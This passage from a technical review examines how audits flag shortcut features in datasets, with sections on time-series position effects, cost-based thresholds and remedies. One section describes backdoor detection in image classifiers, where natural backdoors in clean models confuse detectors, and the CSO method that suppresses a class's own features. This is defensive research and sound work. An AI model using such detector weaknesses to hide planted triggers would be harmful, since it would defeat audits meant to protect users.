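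They then trained two time-series classifiers on the original and the shuffled data, five times each. Mini-Rocket slides short filters along the recording, and Catch-22 computes summary features, most of which depend on order. They counted a dataset as unaffected if average accuracy dropped by no more than the sum of the two standard deviations. For example, a dataset whose accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 would count as unaffected if both standard deviations were 0.02. A looser rule doubled this limit. They also compared Rotation Forest, a method that ignores order, with a leading time-series method on the original data.

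| Comparison | Datasets with little difference (of 112) | With the looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Rocket, original and shuffled | 38 (34%) | 55 (49%) |
| Catch-22, original and shuffled | 36 (32%) | 56 (50%) |
| Rotation Forest and the leading method | 44 (39%) | 60 (54%) |

Zhang and colleagues give two explanations. In some datasets, each step has a fixed meaning. The Strawberry recordings, for example, are light spectra, so each step corresponds to the same wavelength in every recording. In other datasets, the recordings were cut so that the part that identifies the class always falls in nearly the same place.

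So in perhaps a third of the archive, a model can do well from values at fixed positions, with no planted spike. But it may need many positions rather than one. If 100 steps each carry a little information, shuffling them loses nothing, but a gradient spread evenly over them gives a SAG score of only 0.01. Finding single informative steps would require training classifiers on one step at a time, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Their rule can also miss a real drop in accuracy on small datasets, where accuracy varies a lot between runs.

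The published SAG scores suggest that fixed positions alone don't cause many flags. Two of the original datasets, Coffee and Ham, contain spectra, as Strawberry does. Their highest scores are 0.032 and 0.026, two to three times what pure noise would give for recordings of that length but far below 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of losing the alignment by adding meaningless stretches of random length to both ends of each recording. All seven classifiers became significantly less accurate, even when the added stretches made up only a tenth of the original length, and Rotation Forest lost the most accuracy. A feature at a fixed position is therefore legitimate only as long as people keep cutting the recordings in the same way, and it becomes a shortcut if, for example, a hospital's recordings start at varying moments.

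### Natural backdoors

Backdoor detectors also raise false alarms about clean models with strong features. A natural backdoor is a small pattern that moves inputs into a class even though nobody planted it. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports natural backdoors in up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of TrojAI, a US government research programme with a detection competition. These natural backdoors were hard to tell from planted ones and caused many false positives. In one clean photo classifier, the pattern for "junco", a small bird, included the bird's eyes and beak.

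Natural backdoors can look more suspicious than planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an example in which the natural pattern covers 0.9% of the image and a planted trigger covers 4.6%. Neural Cleanse treats smaller patterns as more suspicious, so any size limit that flags this planted trigger would also flag the natural pattern.

Whether a flagged class is a false alarm depends on what the auditor is looking for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), traces natural backdoors to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. If a detector flags "cow" because of the grass, that is a false alarm for an auditor looking for attacks, but not for one looking for shortcuts. If it flags "junco" because of the beak, that is a false alarm for both,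 since the beak is part of the bird. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their MM-BD paper that ruling out features like the beak is, in general, an open problem.

### Suppressing a class's own features

Yang and colleagues reduce these false alarms with a method called class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO. A backdoored class owes its high detection score partly to the trigger and partly to its ordinary features, while a clean class has only its ordinary features. CSO suppresses the ordinary features, so that mainly the trigger's contribution remains. It works with several existing detectors:

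1. Collect about ten clean examples of each class.
2. Find the internal features that the network needs to recognise the class in those examples.
3. Run the detector's usual search, but penalise inputs whose internal features resemble the ones found in step 2.

For MM-BD, the search then maximises

lead of the class over the runner-up − λ × similarity to the class's own features,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is still the lead that the search achieves.

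A linear model shows why this helps. The table gives made-up weights for two classes and three features. The clean examples of class A contain only feature 1, those of class B contain only feature 2, and the trigger for class B is feature 3. The detector looks for the input of length 1 that gives a class the highest raw score.

| | Class A (clean) | Class B (backdoored) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 |
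| Highest raw score | 6 | 3.6 |
| Highest raw score without the class's own feature | 0 | 2 |

Without CSO, the detector would suspect class A, whose ordinary feature is very strong. With CSO, only class B scores above zero.

The gain was smaller in practice. The table shows the false positive rates of three detectors before and after Yang and colleagues added CSO. PT-RED searches for the smallest change that moves most images of one class into another.

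| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |

Each rate comes from ten clean models with five runs per model, so the fall from 14% to 4% means two false flags instead of seven. The method also raised MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 96% for one kind of backdoor, a small patch on images from a single class. A higher threshold would also have reduced false positives, but it could not have raised the detection rate.

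CSO can do what a threshold can't because it also uses clean examples. The defender chooses these examples, and that choice specifies which features are legitimate.

This is also why CSO would be hard to use for shortcuts. A defender can collect clean examples of a backdoored class because the trigger isn't part of ordinary inputs. But in Ibarra and colleagues' experiment, every training example of the shortcut class has the spike. If an auditor took ten of them as clean, CSO would treat the spike as one of the class's own features and suppress it.

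Ten examples from the place of use would avoid this problem, but the auditor could then just run the model on them. If it gets seven of the ten wrong after near-perfect results in training, the auditor hardly needs a gradient score. CSO might still help when a shortcut is too weak to show in ten predictions. Nobody has combined CSO with the SAG score, which has no search step where an auditor could add the penalty.

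### Who decides what is spurious?

So far, "legitimate" has meant that a feature still works where the model will be used. Many researchers use other criteria. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see why their authors called a correlation spurious. Some papers gave more than one reason.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Share of papers |
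|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 44% |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 4% |

These criteria can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides varies with the brightness of the night, because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could still use it to predict the tides quite well. They conclude that spuriousness more often reflects what the developer or user wants, and is rarely a property of the data.

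Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They hold that in language-understanding tasks, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". They therefore want data in which no single word gives any information about the label. They concede that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to sort reviews, not to build a machine that understands them.

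Even they allow exceptions, and one comes from their test on phrases that can belong to a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". Their statistical test flags the combination of "have" and "of". They don't count it as an artifact because "of" almost never belongs to "have" in modern English grammar, which makes this simple feature reliable.

Adebayo and colleagues leave the decision to experts. For them, a signal is spurious if it predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. A hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the child's age, and a doctor can say so at once. An expert may find it much harder to judge a small bump in a sensor recording. (This question is separate from their false alarm measure, which concerns models that don't use the signal at all.)

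Wang and colleagues' work on frequency shortcuts shows that whether a flagged class is a false alarm can depend on the test data. The flagged classes did worse on paintings and cartoons, where the usual textures are missing, but better than the rest on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, and on images altered to fool the model. CCT, the network with the most flagged classes, was about as accurate as ResNet50 on ordinary photographs (80.6% against 80.1%) but more accurate on the degraded ones (57.7% against 48.9%).

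These comparisons show that a model can rely heavily on a feature like these frequencies and still do well on some kinds of new data. They don't prove that the frequencies helped, because the flagged classes may be easier to recognise and CCT differs from ResNet50 in its whole design.

### One flag, different verdicts

The two classes in the original Freezer dataset score 0.104 and 0.097, so a threshold of 0.10 would flag the dataset. Suppose the peak lies just after the fiftieth time step, where the power use of the two freezers is known to differ, and stays there when the auditor retrains the network. Whether the flag is a false alarm then depends heavily on how "false alarm" is defined.

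| Position | Is the flag a false alarm? |
|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, if their rule applied to time steps | No, because no single step should reveal the class |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes, if an engineer traces the difference to the compressors; no, if it comes from the meter |
| Place of use, the definition used here | Yes, if the model will see the same freezers recorded in the same way; no, if the recordings will start at other moments |

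Gardner and colleagues make their claim only about language, so the first row applies it more broadly than they do. Few engineers would accept it for sensor data, where a single measurement, such as peak pressure, can be the right evidence.

At a threshold of 0.10, the audit would flag two of the 24 originals, Freezer and ItalyPowerDemand. The ItalyPowerDemand score is close to what noise would give, so suppose that this flag is false under any definition. With the same data, network and threshold, the audit then has two false positives among 24 clean datasets (8%) if the Freezer feature is legitimate, and one among 23 (4%) if it is a shortcut.

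At a threshold of 0.15, the audit flags none of the originals, so it has no false positives under any definition of a shortcut, but its detection rate still depends on the definition. If the model had to work on recordings that start at varying moments, originals that depend on fixed positions would contain an unplanted shortcut that the audit missed. If this were true of eight of the 24 originals, about the share that Zhang and colleagues found in the whole archive, the audit would have detected 19 of 32 datasets with a shortcut, or 59% instead of 79%.

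## What should a flag lead to before deployment?

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a shortcut, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common shortcuts are among the audited datasets. If shortcuts are rare, most datasets are clean, so even a small false positive rate produces many false flags.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose an organisation audits 1,000 datasets, 50 of which contain a shortcut. At the 79% detection rate that Ibarra and colleagues measured, the audit flags about 40 of the 50 and misses about 10. The number of false flags among the other 950 depends on the false positive rate, which nobody knows well. The table uses three possible rates: an optimistic 1%, the 4% limit that holds if the audited datasets resemble the 24 originals, and 14%, the highest rate compatible with no false flags in 24. The percentages come from unrounded counts.

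| False positive rate | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged datasets with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 40 | 38 | 51% | 1.1% |
| 14% | 40 | 133 | 23% | 1.3% |

At 4%, a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right. Flags are more likely to be right if the organisation audits only risky datasets, such as those pooled from several hospitals. If 300 of the 1,000 contained a shortcut, 89% of the flags would be right at the same 4%, but nearly 9% of the unflagged datasets would contain one.

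The last column shows how likely a dataset is to contain a shortcut after it passes the audit. A pass lowers that chance from 5% to about 1%, but the 79% detection rate behind this figure comes from harmful spikes at the first time step. If only one in five real shortcuts were of this kind and the score missed the rest, the audit would find 8 of the 50. At a false positive rate of 4%, only 17% of its flags would be correct, and a pass would lower the chance of a shortcut only from 5% to 4.4%. Nobody has measured how common the different kinds are, so a pass is good evidence against a point shortcut but weak evidence against any other kind.

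### Setting the threshold by cost

An auditor who can estimate the cost of each kind of error can use it to choose ε. Let π be the share of datasets with a shortcut. The cost of a miss and the cost of a false flag are both counted over and above what the right decision would have cost. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

(rise in detection rate) / (rise in false positive rate) > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false flag) / (cost of a miss).

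When 5% of datasets have a shortcut, (1 − π)/π is 19. On the published scores, lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.11 catches three more of the 24 altered datasets and flags one more of the 24 originals. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 19/3, or about six, times as bad as a false flag. Lowering ε again to 0.07 catches one more altered dataset and flags three more originals, so a miss would have to be more than 57 times as bad.

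The cost of a false flag depends on what the organisation does with flags. In screening, a flag only triggers a check. In gating, it blocks the release of the model. Suppose a missed shortcut costs $200,000, a check $2,000 and a blocked release $100,000. The total cost of errors for the 1,000 datasets would be:

| Threshold ε | Missed shortcuts | False flags | Cost if flags trigger a check | Cost if flags block release |
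|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2 | 158 | **$0.7 million** | $16.3 million |
| 0.11 | 4 | 40 | $0.9 million | $4.8 million |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0 | $2.1 million | **$2.1 million** |
| 0.20 | 21 | 0 | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |

With these costs, the best threshold is 0.07 for screening and 0.15 for gating. Equivalently, a dataset warrants action if its probability of containing a shortcut exceeds the cost of a false flag divided by the combined cost of a false flag and a missed shortcut. This cutoff is about 1% for screening and 33% for gating.

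The gating result is fragile because it depends on no clean dataset scoring above 0.15. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.20 would miss about ten more shortcuts, at a cost of $2.1 million, but it would still save money if it prevented more than 21 blocked releases. The false positive rate would have to fall by only 2.2 percentage points for that to happen, and 24 clean datasets are too few to rule out a drop of that size.

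An organisation can also screen with a low threshold and block a release only if a second test confirms the flag. In the worst case in the first table, 40 flags are right and 133 are false. If the second test confirms 90% of the real shortcuts and 5% of the false flags, about 36 right flags and 7 false ones remain, so 84% are right. This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes on different datasets, so computing the SAG score again on the same network would not help.

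### Adding the feature to other examples

The cheapest second test needs no retraining. Adebayo and colleagues used it to sort the models in their experiments:

1. Take examples that lack the suspected feature and that the model doesn't assign to the suspect class.
2. Add the feature to each one.
3. Count the share that the model now assigns to the suspect class. This share is the spurious score.

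They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for any of their planted signals, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. If an auditor adds a spike to 200 normal recordings and the model now calls 180 of them defective, the score is 0.9. They chose the two cutoffs to get clear-cut models for an experiment, so models that score between 0.1 and 0.85 have no label. An auditor can't discard a model that scores 0.4, but can still interpret the score. If a loose connector put the same spike into normal recordings, the model would misclassify 40% of those it now gets right.

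This test avoids two problems with gradients. If the auditor adds the spike to a normal recording whose other values are near zero, the early-rising and late-rising networks both change their answer, although their SAG scores point to different classes. The test also clears the model that responds only to the difference between the first two measurements, because adding a signal that raises both equally changes none of its predictions. The auditor has to add the whole feature, because raising only the flagged step would change that model's output and seem to confirm a false flag.

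Adding a spike takes one line of code, but adding a pacemaker to a chest X-ray is harder. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) use an image generator to add or remove such features while changing as little else as possible, then measure how the classifier's confidence shifts. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their automatic edits by hand and found that 94 had left the correct label unchanged. When an edit changes the correct label, a correct prediction is counted as an error.

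### Masking the step and retraining

The repaired-copy procedure already trains networks with and without the suspicious time step, so the auditor can also compare their accuracy on held-out recordings. If accuracy stays the same, the network doesn't need the step, and removing it is probably harmless. If accuracy falls, the step contained information about the label that the rest of the recording lacked, but that information could be either a shortcut or legitimate evidence. The auditor can tell which by comparing the networks on recordings from the place of use, where removing a shortcut should raise accuracy and removing legitimate evidence should lower it.

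Small differences between a few training runs are easy to misread. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained the same model with five random seeds. The standard deviation of one accuracy measure was 0.003 over the first three runs and 0.025 over all five.

### Testing on data from another source

A few labelled recordings from where the model will be used are enough to reveal a shortcut as severe as the spike in GunPoint. Suppose the auditor tests the model on 20 new recordings and fails it if it gets 15 or fewer right. A model with 90% accuracy, as on the original GunPoint data, would fail about 4% of the time, while one with 49% accuracy, as after training with the spike, would fail more than 99% of the time. Detecting a shortcut that lowers accuracy by only a few points would take hundreds of recordings.

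Unlabelled data from elsewhere can be useful if the right answer is obvious. Wang trained a model to find six grape diseases in photographs and draw a box around each diseased area. One class, mosaic virus, had the fewest examples but the highest accuracy. The labellers had mostly drawn boxes around whole leaves for mosaic virus and around small spots for the other diseases. Wang then ran the model on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, so any grape disease it reported was an error. Mosaic virus made up 5% of the boxes in the training data but 66% of these errors.

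Next came retraining with one change at a time:

- **Shrinking the mosaic virus boxes** to a quarter of their area cut the errors naming that disease by 66%, and all errors by 35%.
- **Deleting the class** cut all errors by only 23%. Errors naming another disease, downy mildew, rose almost sixfold.
- **Shrinking another disease's boxes** was meant as a control, but it also cut the mosaic virus errors by 44%.
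- **Enlarging the boxes of a third disease** to whole leaves did not attract any errors to it.

The size of the boxes affected how many errors went to the class, but it doesn't explain why they went there. Wang first suspected that the model reacted to large green areas, but withdrew that explanation after testing it. An auditor can therefore confirm that something is wrong with a class without finding the cue, and deleting the flagged class may just move the errors elsewhere.

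### Varying how strongly the model encodes the feature

The most compute-intensive of these tests comes from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), by Brown and colleagues. It is for features such as age, which can be both a legitimate sign of disease and a shortcut. The researchers gave the network a second task, predicting the patient's age from the same internal features. They strengthened or reversed the training signal from this task to make the network encode age more or less strongly. They trained 125 networks (25 settings with five random seeds each) and measured how unevenly each one performed across ages. If performance becomes more uneven as the encoding gets stronger, the test indicates a shortcut.

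The table gives the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and how uneven performance is. A negative value points to a shortcut, because a larger error means the network encodes age less.

| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same task, link with age strengthened | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same task, ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |
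| Acne | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The acne result shows why this test can be worth the effort. The test found no shortcut, even though several facts suggested one: patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age and performed unevenly across ages. The acne model passed only narrowly, though, because its value of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-ray data.

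The test needs a record of the feature for each example, and it shows whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm the shortcut does. It would also fail on the perfectly reliable spikes of Ibarra and colleagues. Predicting such a spike is the same task as predicting the label, so the auditor couldn't weaken one without weakening the other.

### What a wrong removal costs

If the team acts on a mistaken flag, the model may lose useful evidence. Even removing a real shortcut can lower accuracy for some people. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with and without information about whether the person was wearing earrings.

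| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The overall loss of one point hides a gain of 26 points for one group and a loss of 11 for another.

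Removing a spurious feature can make a model worse even when the feature adds no information. Suppose the right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many models fit it perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest weights. Without s, that model is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + z₂ and is closer to the truth. If s had been z₁ − 3z₂, using it would have made the model worse. The effect comes from having too little data to determine all the weights, and in one of the experiments it shrank as the training set grew, so it is a particular concern for datasets as small as GunPoint.

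Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. When they removed hair colour, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Newer methods still lose some average accuracy. In a comparison in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), a method that trains a model to do well on its worst-performing group lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points on four standard datasets and raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 42 points. That is a good trade if the shortcut is real, but if the flag is false, the team may lose average accuracy and gain little.

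Removing a wrongly flagged feature sometimes barely lowers accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained a film-review model not to depend on words that had failed their reliance test, its accuracy went from 92.1% to between 91.9% and 92.0%. A different method, which erases the suspect features from the model's internal representation, lowered accuracy by about 15 points on a sentence-pair task, even though the features had passed the test. The choice of remedy can therefore affect accuracy more than whether the flag was right.

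Erasing a shortcut is risky because a network may store it together with other features. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) planted a timestamp in photographs of blond people, often with a white box beside it. Suppressing the timestamp inside the network also suppressed the features stored with it, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell significantly. Separating the timestamp from the other features first avoided most of the damage. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) instead limits the damage by applying the correction only to inputs that meet a set condition, such as the artefact having influenced the prediction.

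Another option is to leave every feature in place and correct the model's probabilities. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that a model trained on biased data learns different disease rates for patients with and without the shortcut feature, which makes it overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. They adjust its outputs so that both groups start from the same rate. For patients whose disease status was the opposite of what the shortcut suggested, this raised the AUC from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73. The adjustment requires knowing which patients have the feature.

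For time series, Kraus and colleagues penalize the network during training for relying on time steps that a person has marked as misleading. On the metal press data, this raised test accuracy from 0.66 to 0.78 when some of the misleading regions were marked, and to 0.82 when all of them were. Matching the speeds of the runs had given 0.95, so improving the data worked much better than the penalty. In a separate test, the method still worked well when up to 10% of the marks were in random places, which suggests that a few wrongly marked steps do little harm.

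### What the law asks for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and must also identify gaps in the data. The data must reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, and this requirement is the closest to the shortcut problem. The article doesn't prescribe a score, a threshold or an acceptable false positive rate.

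These duties don't apply yet. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as many medical devices, have until August 2028. The amendment left the data duties for the Annex III areas unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for delaying the duties without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

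An X-ray classifier will usually fall under Article 10, but one that sorts metal parts usually won't unless it has a safety function. A provider that has to comply could use a SAG report to document one part of the examination for bias. The report could not show that the data reflect the place of use, because the score uses only the training data and the model.
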